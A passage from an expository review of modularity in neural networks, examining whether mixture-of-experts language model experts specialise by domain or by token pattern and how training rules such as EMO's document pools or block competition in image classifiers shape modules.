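The units of AlexNet also differ from face cells in how they respond over time. They process an image in a single pass, and their face and object axes remained correlated in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The switch in face cells probably depends on connections within the cortex that let cells influence one another repeatedly. Shi and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a recurrent network whose units inhibited one another, but Doris Tsao, who took part in the study, told The Transmitter that the team lacks "clinching evidence" for this explanation. If the code changes during a response, a face cell could fit the pattern-based definition at 80 milliseconds and look more like part of a face module at 130 milliseconds.

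Brains and networks also learn from different images. The human visual cortex has large areas that respond to bodies. Prince and colleagues trained a network that developed very few body units, and they suggest that ImageNet may not contain enough variety in poses and social interactions. An artificial network could therefore lack a module that exists in the cortex because of its training images, even if both systems learn in similar ways.

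## What experts in language models specialise in

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model contains sub-networks, called experts, that its designers laid out before training. Researchers therefore know where each expert begins and ends, and can study directly what each one does. The model processes text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and predicts the next token. At certain layers, a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of the experts. The branches of InceptionV1 also had fixed boundaries, but every image passed through all of them, whereas most tokens never reach a given expert.

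### How a router assigns tokens

Let $x$ be the layer's representation of a token, which also carries information about the preceding text. The router gives each of the $N$ experts a score $r_i\cdot x$, where $r_i$ is a list of weights learned in training. It turns the scores into probabilities and combines the outputs of the $k$ experts with the highest ones:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{r_i\cdot x}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r_j\cdot x}},\qquad y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

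Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k=2$, the layer computes the outputs of only the first two experts. Some models rescale the remaining weights so they add up to 1.

Training usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly, since a router can otherwise come to rely on a few experts. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, used

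$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_iP_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when all experts are used equally and $N$ when every token goes to the same one. This affects which jobs are possible. OLMoE, an openly released model, uses 8 of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert handles an eighth of all tokens. An expert for a subject that makes up 1% of the text would have to take a lot of other text as well.

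### Tokens or domains

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer. It compares how often the model's router picked each expert on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text divided by source. It reports no obvious patterns by topic in the first, middle or last layer. Only a set of synthetic maths problems had a marginally different distribution of experts. But in computer code, indentation tokens always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

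Xue and colleagues examined routing by domain, language, task and token in OpenMoE, which uses 2 of 32 experts per token. They concluded that routing depends mainly on the token's identity, with little influence from context. These assignments formed early in training and barely changed afterwards.

Dai and colleagues (2024), on DeepSeekMoE, and Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), on OLMoE, are usually cited for the view that experts specialise in domains. Such reports typically compare how active each expert is on text from different fields. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE and five other models using nine groups of text, including code, medicine and mathematics. They identified the experts associated with each group from one set of documents, then counted routing decisions on another set. In OLMoE,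 an average of about 17% of experts were associated with each group, and their share of that group's routing was 13.5 percentage points higher than their share for the other groups. The difference ranged from 3.7 points in Qwen1.5 to 26.0 in Qwen3.

These findings can look contradictory even when the models behave alike. Suppose a model reads equal amounts of mathematics and fiction, and digits make up 30% of the tokens in mathematics and 2% in fiction. If the router sends expert A every digit and nothing else, about 94% of A's tokens come from mathematics. A comparison of domains would make A look like a mathematics expert, although its routing doesn't depend on the domain. Conversely, if the router sends everything in chemistry texts to expert B, a comparison of tokens would show "benzene" nearly always going to B, because the word rarely occurs elsewhere.

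Averages over broad domains can also hide specialisation. An expert that handles geometry in mathematics, genetics in biology and contracts in law could receive 5% of the tokens in each field, so comparing the fields would show no difference.

Separating the two explanations requires holding the token fixed and changing the domain, or the reverse. If the choice of expert still depends on the domain once the token is known, $I(\text{expert};\text{domain}\mid\text{token})$ is above zero. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, tested this on a small scale with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by placing the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about code. The first layer used mostly the same experts in both cases, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Zhou and colleagues compared the parts of experts that mattered most for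 each domain, and report that most of the difference between domains remained when they looked only at tokens that occur in all of them.

Prediction gives a similar picture. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested how well one can tell from a token alone which experts will process it. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases found):

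$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In a late layer of OLMoE, the token alone gave a score of 0.56. Adding the previous token raised this to 0.63, and features from a sparse autoencoder, which can reflect the wider context, raised it to 0.74. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30, 0.36 and 0.73. Token identity therefore explains much of the routing in the OLMoE layer and much less in the gpt-oss-20b layer.

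The models may differ for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE ignored context because it was undertrained. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 26.2% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. They attribute Mixtral's lack of specialisation to "sparse upcycling", which starts training with experts copied from an existing network. But when Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, they got a similar result. Some experts received a highly disproportionate amount of code or scientific papers, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the collection.

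### Routing and the geometry of the representation

Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation comes from the geometry of the representation, meaning which tokens have similar representations, and not from the router itself. Let $R$ be the matrix of the router's weights. The scores for two representations $x$ and $x'$ then satisfy

$$\lVert Rx-Rx'\rVert\le\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the most that the router can stretch any vector. Nearby representations must therefore receive similar scores. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which representations vary most, and found the expected relationship in five trained models.

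They describe similar representations as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the inequality supports only sufficiency. For example, a router that ignores the second coordinate gives $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ the same scores. In the trained models too, very different representations sometimes received similar scores.

The inequality also does not specify what makes two representations similar. The router will tend to send biology texts to the same experts if the model represents those texts similarly, and the same is true of commas. Geometry explains how experts can come to specialise in either, so it is compatible with both accounts of specialisation.

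The experiments are stronger evidence against broad domain experts. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 language models, and compared the experts that handled 80% of the tokens in each solution. When two models solved the same problem, their solutions shared only about 60% of these experts, about the same share as when one model solved different problems. Which model wrote a solution affected the choice of experts at least as much as the mathematical content did.

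In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model was reading them. The active experts diverged once the model began to answer the exam question. Wang and colleagues suggest that late layers may represent the output the model is about to produce. Someone who examined only the prompts could therefore conclude that these experts do not specialise.

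*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) tests whether experts occupy separate regions of the representation. Across six models, the directions associated with different experts overlapped heavily, but the experts still differed enough for the router's choice to matter. When the preceding context of the route was held fixed, the selected expert fitted its token better than control experts did in all 39 comparisons.

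### Single units inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) propose that experts are neither domain specialists nor simple token processors. They first tested whether the units inside experts have clearer roles than those in dense models, which use the same feedforward network for every token.

They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of documents written in LaTeX (a typesetting language), 20 properties of computer code and 10 properties of plain text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the property and half without. They picked the $k$ units whose average activity differed most between the two halves and trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those units alone. If one unit is enough to detect the concept, the concept does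 not have to be spread over many. They tried values of $k$ from 1 to 64, and for each concept reported the best result from any layer or expert.

The MoE models did better, especially with a single unit, where their F1 scores were often nearly perfect. OLMoE outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to do better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, had clearer units than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

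Part of this advantage may come from searching more candidates, which is likely to raise the best score by chance. OLMoE has 1,024 experts with 1,024 units each, or about 1.05 million candidates, compared with about 352,000 in OLMo-7B. The test of each expert also used only tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router may already have partly separated tokens with the property from those without it. This filtering can change the share of tokens that have the property. If that share is 90%, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 score of 0.95.

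The concepts are patterns in the sense used here, since they recur in many subjects. The results therefore suggest that experts contain units for individual patterns. They do not settle whether a whole expert has a single job.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next asked a language model to describe what each expert does. The router's weight alone does not show how much an expert contributes, because a selected expert can still produce an output close to zero. They therefore measured the size of its contribution to the representation,

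$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert,$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the expert's routing weight. From 2 million tokens of text, divided into passages of 32 tokens, they collected the 40 passages in which each expert had its largest effects. Gemini 3 Flash Preview received 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. The same model then had to use the label to tell 10 other passages from the expert's collection apart from 10 passages belonging to other experts in the same layer.

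The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Some described small parts of words, such as the endings of chemical names, and others described grammar, such as what follows "and" or "or". An expert in OLMoE's last layer was active inside LaTeX formatting and made closing brackets more likely. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow linguistic or semantic tasks.

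However, their examples also include an expert for patents and legal documents, which they describe as close to a domain expert. One expert in Qwen3 responded to Iranian provinces and districts, and one in OLMoE responded to the rules of role-playing games. These are narrow subjects that resemble domains, even if they are called tasks.

To check whether the labels described real effects, the researchers wrote new sentences, each with a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In a sentence about addressing the elephant in the room, the trigger is the "the" before "room" and the target is "room". They tested ten experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 sentences per expert. For each sentence, they used an approximation called direct logit attribution to estimate how much the expert's output directly raised the target word's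 score.

In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest. But OLMoE uses only eight of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. First place is stronger evidence. The router selected the expert in most cases when given the expert's own sentences, but in only about 20% of cases when given sentences written for other experts. Random selection would give 12.5%. The labels therefore helped to predict when an expert would be active.

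Direct logit attribution estimates an expert's immediate effect on the output scores without ablating the expert. It leaves out the expert's effects through later layers, and an expert in layer 4 of OLMoE has 11 layers after it. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels by ablation, which could show whether removing the LaTeX expert stops the model from closing brackets while leaving its other abilities intact.

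### Broad subjects, narrow subjects and operations

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without written labels. They divided the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters, and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, with $M=\frac12(P+Q)$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

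$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}.$$

The measure of difference between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the late layers of OLMoE, the words that experts promoted differed from the average much more when there were 5,000 clusters than when there were 10.

A small example shows what this gap can establish. Suppose there are 100 equally common clusters, and they form ten broad groups of ten. Three imaginary experts would have these scores:

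| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 groups | Score with 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one broad group | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One cluster from each broad group | 0 | 0.76 |
| A single cluster | 0.76 | 0.96 |

A pure domain expert has the same score at both levels, so the gap is evidence that late experts do more than promote everything in a broad subject. But the gap does not distinguish an expert that performs an operation from one that covers a narrow subject. Herbst and colleagues give "bees and honey" as an example of a fine-grained theme. An expert that promoted only such words would match the last row of the table, and so could an expert for closing brackets.

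The bracket expert can also be described without a third kind of module. It responds to a pattern, unfinished LaTeX, in a fixed way, by making a closing bracket more likely. Herbst and colleagues compare many experts to key-value memories, in which the key matches something in the input and the value is what the memory then adds. The other examples also pair an input pattern with a set of words that become more likely.

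An operation, in the stronger sense described earlier, applies the same procedure to different inputs. If the bracket expert also closed round brackets in mathematics and quotation marks in fiction, "closing whatever is open" would describe it better than any one pattern. A stricter test would use a new pair of symbols, defined in the prompt as opening and closing marks, because the model could not have memorised the right response. If the expert works only in LaTeX, a pattern paired with a response is enough to describe it.

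Some networks have experts that are almost pure pairs of this kind. In the specially designed model described in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), each expert has rank 1, so it can only add multiples of one fixed vector. About 15% of these experts promoted words from a single category, such as time, geography or finance. Changing the experts' activity could steer the model's output, which is more direct causal evidence than attribution. But the design restricts what each expert can do, so the result does not show that experts in ordinary models are this simple.

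An expert's response also does not have to match the pattern that selects it. *Beyond Routing* (2026) reports that experts in vision models can amplify features other than those the router uses to select them. A description based only on incoming tokens could therefore miss part of what an expert does. Lange and colleagues found a similar difference in image classifiers, where clusters based on responses differed from clusters based on effects.

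A defender of the task-based definition can still treat closing a bracket as a small task, because someone could test it separately. But if tasks can be this small, the two definitions pick out nearly the same module, and whether experts follow tasks or patterns becomes mostly a question of wording.

### How much a written label can show

Herbst and colleagues examined several labels that failed. One OLMoE expert was active after word beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we". The language model that wrote the labels described it as an expert for the endings of names, brands and technical terms, because the passages included words like "upholstered" and "Wehrmacht". Another expert received a label about abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but the label did not cover the other nine. A third was active before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", but its label covered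 only verbs of achievement. That label had perfect precision and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 score was 0.18.

The scoring caught these mistakes, but a label can pass the test and describe only a small part of what an expert does. The 40 passages came from about 62,500, and in OLMoE an average expert would process around 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. The passages used to write and confirm a label were all ones where the expert responded most strongly. The InceptionV1 curve detector had a similar problem, since strong activity reliably indicated a curve but was rare.

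Lasy and colleagues tested the labelling method on a wider range of passages. For each expert, 15 passages contained tokens the router had sent to it and 85 did not. The scoring model had to find a specific match in context, so a shared word was not enough. Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. A plain list of each expert's most frequent tokens scored higher on OLMoE, at 0.34. Of the written labels for OLMoE, 19% scored zero.

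These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Answering "yes" every time gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the passages are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are. The two tests also used different language models and instructions. But the drop suggests that the original labels describe an expert's strongest effects much better than its everyday routing. The test by Lasy and colleagues, however, counts every selected token equally, even if the expert contributed almost nothing to it.

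Their own method, RouterInterp, shows the language model examples grouped by up to 45 sparse-autoencoder features per expert. It scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. With one of the two autoencoder settings they tried on gpt-oss-20b, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.47, so more than half of the "yes" answers were wrong. The labels are useful hypotheses about experts but too inaccurate to define modules.

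### Several jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues use the "superposed specialisation hypothesis" to explain the difficulty. It holds that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics or patterns. One expert's description mentioned herbs and spices as well as C and C++ preprocessor directives. Another combined medical conditions with electronic components.

They give two reasons to expect this. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Second, the penalty for uneven use encourages the router to spread each batch of training text over all the experts. If a small batch contains only a few topics, the router has to divide each topic among many experts. Wang and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues found models lost their specialisation by topic when training balanced the use of experts within small batches.

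To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted their written descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. A perfectly coherent expert would have all its features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. Each expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one of gpt-oss-20b. Experts were more coherent than random sets of features but far from having a single subject.

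The test can make an expert that performs one operation look as if it does several jobs. For example, an expert that closed brackets in LaTeX, C and legal citations could have features in three clusters. The test also has the problems of sparse autoencoders, whose features can change with the random seed. Even so, the pairs of unrelated topics are hard to explain as one operation. If experts do combine several jobs, the boundaries between them, which made them a convenient test, are not the boundaries of modules under either definition.

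Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for domains among the units inside experts. For each text domain $d$, they scored unit $i$ of expert $e$ by its total contribution to the layer's output:

$$I_i^e(d)=\lVert w_i^e\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t\big(p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the routing weight for token $t$, $a_i^e(t)$ is the unit's activity, and $w_i^e$ is the list of weights through which the unit affects the output. The highest-scoring 6.25% of units in each layer were selected. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these units, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

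Two samples from the same domain agree partly because the same experts are active in both. But after accounting for how many units each expert contributed, the overlap was still 22–40 percentage points higher than chance. The domain therefore influences both which experts the router selects and which units matter inside an expert. This could reconcile the two views, because an expert can receive more tokens from one domain and still contain units for several others.

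The division between domains is only partial, and the format of the text also affects which units are selected. Zhou and colleagues found that the units selected for multiple-choice questions and for free-form generation overlapped by only about 35%, even within the same category of content or language. The overlap between samples in the same format was 61–67%. Some of what looks like specialisation in a subject may therefore reflect the form of the text.

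Zhou and colleagues report that removing a domain's most important units shows that the model relies on them. The task-based definition of a module also requires that removing the units leave other domains intact. In a pruning experiment, they kept half of the expert units in Qwen3, chosen for their importance across eleven domains, and the model scored 0.6% on a standard programming test. When they chose the same number of units using only five domains that involve generating text, the model scored 63.4% and retained 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. The broader selection had therefore left out some of the units needed for programming, but the experiment compared mixtures of domains and did not isolate a module for any one of them.

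## Training experiments on which kind of module forms

Standard training of a mixture-of-experts language model has no rule that keeps the experts for one subject together. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) added such a rule, trained the same architecture on the same text with and without it, and compared the modules that formed. Other researchers have changed the training of image classifiers and small networks, either by limiting which units an input can use or by penalizing connections.

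### One pool of experts per document

EMO has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token. One expert is always active, and the router chooses among the other 127. In a standard model, the router picks experts for each token separately, but EMO restricts all tokens from the same document to a shared pool of experts. Because documents usually keep to one domain, this restriction pushes text from the same domain toward the same experts without domain labels.

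Let $p_t$ be the router's probabilities for token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens. The pool $\mathcal D$ contains the $d$ experts with the highest average probability:

$$\mathcal D=\text{top } d \text{ of } \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t .$$

The router ignores every expert outside the pool and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal D}p_t(j)}\qquad\text{for } i\in\mathcal D.$$

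Each token then goes to the experts with the highest $\hat p_t$. Suppose a biology text has only three tokens, the layer has four experts, the pool holds two and each token uses one:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "enzyme" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "protein" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

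The pool consists of experts 2 and 3. A standard router would send the comma to expert 1, but here it goes to expert 2, whose rescaled probability is $0.30/0.35\approx0.86$. Expert 2 therefore learns to handle commas in biology texts, and documents with other pools train other experts on commas. This makes it harder for a single expert to handle all commas, as a pattern-based module would.

A smaller pool makes the rule stricter. A pool of 8 would send every token in a document to the same experts, while a pool of 127 would be standard routing. In a shorter training run with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, when it used 32 experts, and 33.6% when it used all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, which raised the score to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

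The penalty that balances the use of experts is commonly calculated over only a few documents at a time. This conflicted with the shared pool and made training unstable, so they had to calculate it over many more documents.

### Running part of the model

The final EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same text. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU and the standard model 42.4%. EMO scored lower on the other four sets of tests, by at most 1.9 percentage points.

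They then tested how well each model worked with only some of its experts. For each of 16 subject areas in MMLU and 13 in a harder version, they used sample questions to find the experts in each layer with the highest average routing probability, and discarded the rest.

| Experts kept | Average loss in EMO | Average loss in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
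| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

A 15-point loss would reduce the standard model's MMLU score to about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores also fell to chance as the number of randomly chosen experts shrank, so EMO's results depended on choosing the right experts.

The experiment shows that a small set of experts is enough for a domain, but not whether the model would still perform well in other domains without those experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in applications for children, but the main tests kept a domain's experts and removed the others.

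The selected sets must also overlap. If each of the 16 MMLU areas keeps 32 of the 128 experts in a layer, the average expert belongs to four of the 16 sets. With only 16 experts per area, the average is still two. EMO's groups are therefore closer to overlapping sets of experts than to separate modules for each subject.

The "other" category collects questions that do not fit the named subjects. In the shorter training runs, EMO's reduced models did worse on it than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that abilities are localised in groups of experts, since a miscellaneous category has no group of its own. They left the category out of their averages, so the small losses apply only to questions with a clear subject.

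### Words, subjects and levels

To find patterns in the two models' routing across documents, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped tokens with similar routing into 32 clusters. An AI system then wrote short descriptions of the clusters. The standard model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, which fits the earlier reports of experts that follow words or punctuation. EMO's clusters included health, news reporting and US politics.

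A second comparison used 20 million documents already labeled with one of 24 domains. In the standard model, the average use of experts had a cosine similarity above 0.6 for most pairs of domains. In EMO, the similarity was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. Early layers showed little division by domain in either model, so the pool rule did not produce the same kind of group throughout the network.

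These clusters describe a token's routing across all the experts, so individual experts could still be more specialized. In a pool of 32 experts for health, each token uses only a few, and one expert might handle commas in health texts while another handles drug names. EMO's pools could then fit the task-based definition while its individual experts fit the pattern-based one.

### Whether EMO's modules are truer or more useful

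The two models had the same architecture and training text, and almost the same overall accuracy, but their routing depended on different properties of the text. The data therefore did not determine which kind of module formed. Each definition can fit one of these networks without applying to networks in general.

Wang and colleagues also tested introducing the pool rule late in training. They took the standard model after 1 trillion tokens and applied the rule only during the final 50 billion, about 5% of its training. With a quarter of its experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, and with an eighth it lost 6.9. EMO, which was trained with the rule from the start, lost 1.4 and 2.9. Introducing the rule late made the standard model much easier to divide by subject, though not as easy as EMO.

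A defender of the task-based definition could point out that EMO received no list of domains. The rule required only that all tokens in a document share a pool of experts, and groups such as health and politics emerged because similar documents repeatedly used similar experts. This is evidence that the text contains a domain structure that a language model can use with little loss of accuracy. But the designers chose to make tokens share a pool by document. If they had chosen part of speech instead, the groups would probably have been grammatical.

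EMO's modules are more useful for someone who wants to run a medical model on a computer with limited memory. They do not help explain the standard model, whose routing follows prepositions and articles more closely than subject matter. Calling them truer would require evidence that networks form them without the pool rule, and the standard model is evidence against that.

### Modules that compete for images

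Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made parts of an image classifier compete. They divided a layer of 512 units into $K$ blocks. For each image, the network uses only the most active block and sets the others to zero. If $E_k(x)$ is the length of block $k$'s activity vector for image $x$, the probabilities used in training are

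$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{E_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{E_j(x)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how much a difference in activity matters. In the main version of the method, the blocks have soft borders and compete for a fixed total width.

Training adds two terms to the classification error. Both use entropy, $H(q)=-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k$, which is zero when one block has all the probability and highest when all blocks are equally likely. For a batch of $B$ images with average probabilities $\bar q$, the added cost is

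$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big)-H(\bar q).$$

The first term favours a clear choice of block for each image, and the second favours equal use of the blocks across images. Without the second term, a slightly more active block could be chosen for more images, learn more from them and eventually be chosen for all of them.

With four blocks, the cost is $2-2=0$ bits if every block is equally likely for every image. It is also zero if every image uses the same block, because both terms are then zero. The cost reaches its minimum of $-2$ bits only if each image is assigned to one block with certainty and each block receives a quarter of the images. The cost is the negative of the mutual information between the image and the chosen block. The class labels affect training only through the classification error, not through this cost.

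The main comparison used four blocks in the second of three fully connected layers. Of the other networks, one was trained normally and another was trained with a penalty that encourages clusters in the weights, taken from *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*). In these two networks, the "chosen" block was the most active one, and the other blocks stayed on. The last column gives the mutual information between an image's class and its chosen block, in bits, with a maximum of 2.

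| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Class information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.05 bits |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.07 bits |
| ImageNet-100 | Competition | 57.8% | 0.94 bits |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 47.8% | 0.16 bits |
| CIFAR-100 | Clustered weights | 49.0% | 0.20 bits |
| CIFAR-100 | Competition | 48.9% | 0.71 bits |

Competition made the blocks much more informative about class with little change in accuracy. On ImageNet-100, classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, also had the same main block about three times as often as expected by chance.

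The number of blocks partly determined how broad the groups were. Rossigneux and Haroun independently trained networks with four and eight blocks. Of the pairs of classes that shared a block in the four-block network, 28% also shared one in the eight-block network. About 14% would have done so by chance, and about 48% if the eight-block network had split each group of 25 classes in half. The smaller groups were therefore partly subdivisions of the larger ones.

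### What class information leaves out

The mutual information score can detect specialisation only if a block is selected more often for some classes than for others. Suppose a network has two blocks, and half the photographs in every class show a wheel. If one block is selected whenever a wheel is visible and the other is selected otherwise, the choice of block gives 1 bit of information about whether a wheel is visible but 0 bits about class. The score would therefore be zero even though the first block is a perfect wheel module.

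A high score doesn't rule out pattern-based modules either, because a pattern can be more common in some classes than in others. For example, the block for dogs might respond to fur, and the block for vehicles to wheels. Measuring how much information the blocks carry about such patterns within each class could distinguish task-based modules from pattern-based ones.

Such patterns could explain much of the choice of block. In another set of runs with four blocks, class accounted for only 46% of the maximum information under competition, although the network used all four blocks almost equally. The choice of block depends only on the image, so the rest of the variation must come from differences between images of the same class.

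Rossigneux and Haroun also removed blocks to test whether they mattered for particular classes. They assigned each class to the block that won most of its images, then removed one block at a time. This table gives the average loss in percentage points on the removed block's own classes, followed by the loss on all the others:

| Training | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 / 21.6 | 19.9 / 13.1 |
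| Clustered weights | 37.4 / 15.5 | 24.5 / 10.6 |
| Competition | 22.4 / 11.4 | 27.3 / 9.2 |

In the second layer, the difference between the two losses was 11.0 points under competition and 10.6 in the ordinary network. The ordinary network's blocks were arbitrary sets of neighbouring units, so assigning each class to its most active block was enough to produce a difference of this size. Competition had a clearer effect in the third layer, where the difference was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. Each method was trained only once. Even in the third layer, removing a block also harmed classes assigned to other blocks.

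The blocks still had to compete during training for one of them to work alone. Another version of the network was trained with the same two entropy terms but with all its blocks active. Its most active block became informative about class, but the network performed poorly when restricted to that block. As with EMO, identifying a specialised part did not guarantee that the network could use it without the rest.

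The method worked better in later layers. Applying it to the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, but applying it to the second or third slightly increased accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that features in the first layer are still too general to divide this way.

### Clusters that do not follow classes

The clusterability penalty changes the weights without choosing blocks for particular inputs. The experimenters divide the units into groups and reward the network for concentrating its weights inside them. A simple way to measure this is the share of squared weights that connect units in the same group:

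$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same group}}w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2}.$$

$C$ is about 0.25 with four equal groups and evenly distributed weights, and 1 when no connections cross between groups. A training method can reduce classification error while rewarding a high $C$.

The evidence on what these clusters do is mixed. Golechha reported separate, smaller circuits for CIFAR-10 labels in an earlier version of this work. But according to Rossigneux and Haroun, the later work by Golechha and colleagues found that the clusters did not reliably become more specialised by task than clusters in ordinary networks. Both findings could be true, because a label could depend on fewer weights in every cluster without any cluster becoming a module for that label.

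The clusters might represent patterns that nobody measured, since the penalty depends only on the weights and favours neither classes nor patterns. For example, one cluster might process colour and another texture, with the output layer combining them to recognise all the classes. The most active cluster would then reveal little about the class, although each cluster had a clear role. In InceptionV1, colour detectors and curve detectors formed in separate branches without anyone assigning them there, which shows that limited connections can lead to such a division.

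The blocks in Rossigneux and Haroun's clustered networks may specialise in image features other than class. Across images, the entropy of the most active block in the second layer was about 1.94 bits, close to the 2-bit maximum for four blocks. Class accounted for only about 0.07 bits of this, so the other 1.87 bits must depend on something else in the images, perhaps colour, background or pose.

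However, this is not yet evidence for pattern-based modules, since any division of the units tracks some property of the images. Experimenters would need to label several patterns in advance and test whether the clusters tracked them better than arbitrary groups of units in an ordinary network. They would also need to test whether removing a cluster affected the network's use of its pattern, because Lange and colleagues found different groups when they grouped units by their responses than when they grouped them by their effects.

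### Few connections and few units

In their original experiment, Béna and Goodman found that two sub-networks specialised in separate digits only when there were very few connections between them. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they tested what else affects specialisation, using smaller sub-networks and a wider range of designs. With 25 units in each sub-network, specialisation scores again rose sharply only when structural modularity ($Q$) was near its maximum. Specialisation was weak even above $Q=0.4$.

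Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were the same, and specialisation fell when the digits were strongly correlated. In the idealised networks of Dorrell and colleagues, by contrast, correlation alone did not cause mixing if every combination of extreme values could occur. But Béna and Goodman scored whole halves of a network rather than single units, and their networks had no energy penalty.

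Specialisation was stronger when the two halves received letters from separate sets, which made learning to recognise one input less useful for recognising the other. It also depended on the wiring outside the halves. The number of connections between the halves mattered most when each received only one digit, while the size of the halves mattered most when both received both digits. Networks with larger halves specialised less because each half could recognise both digits alone, which a small half could not do well enough.

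These results suggest that separate tasks do not produce separate modules if the network has enough resources to mix them. They do not favour either definition, because each digit was both an input pattern and a task the experimenters had named. In some networks, one half made most of the final decisions while the other supplied information, which is closer to a division by operation than by digit. Béna and Goodman note that this could also count as specialisation, although their measures do not detect it.

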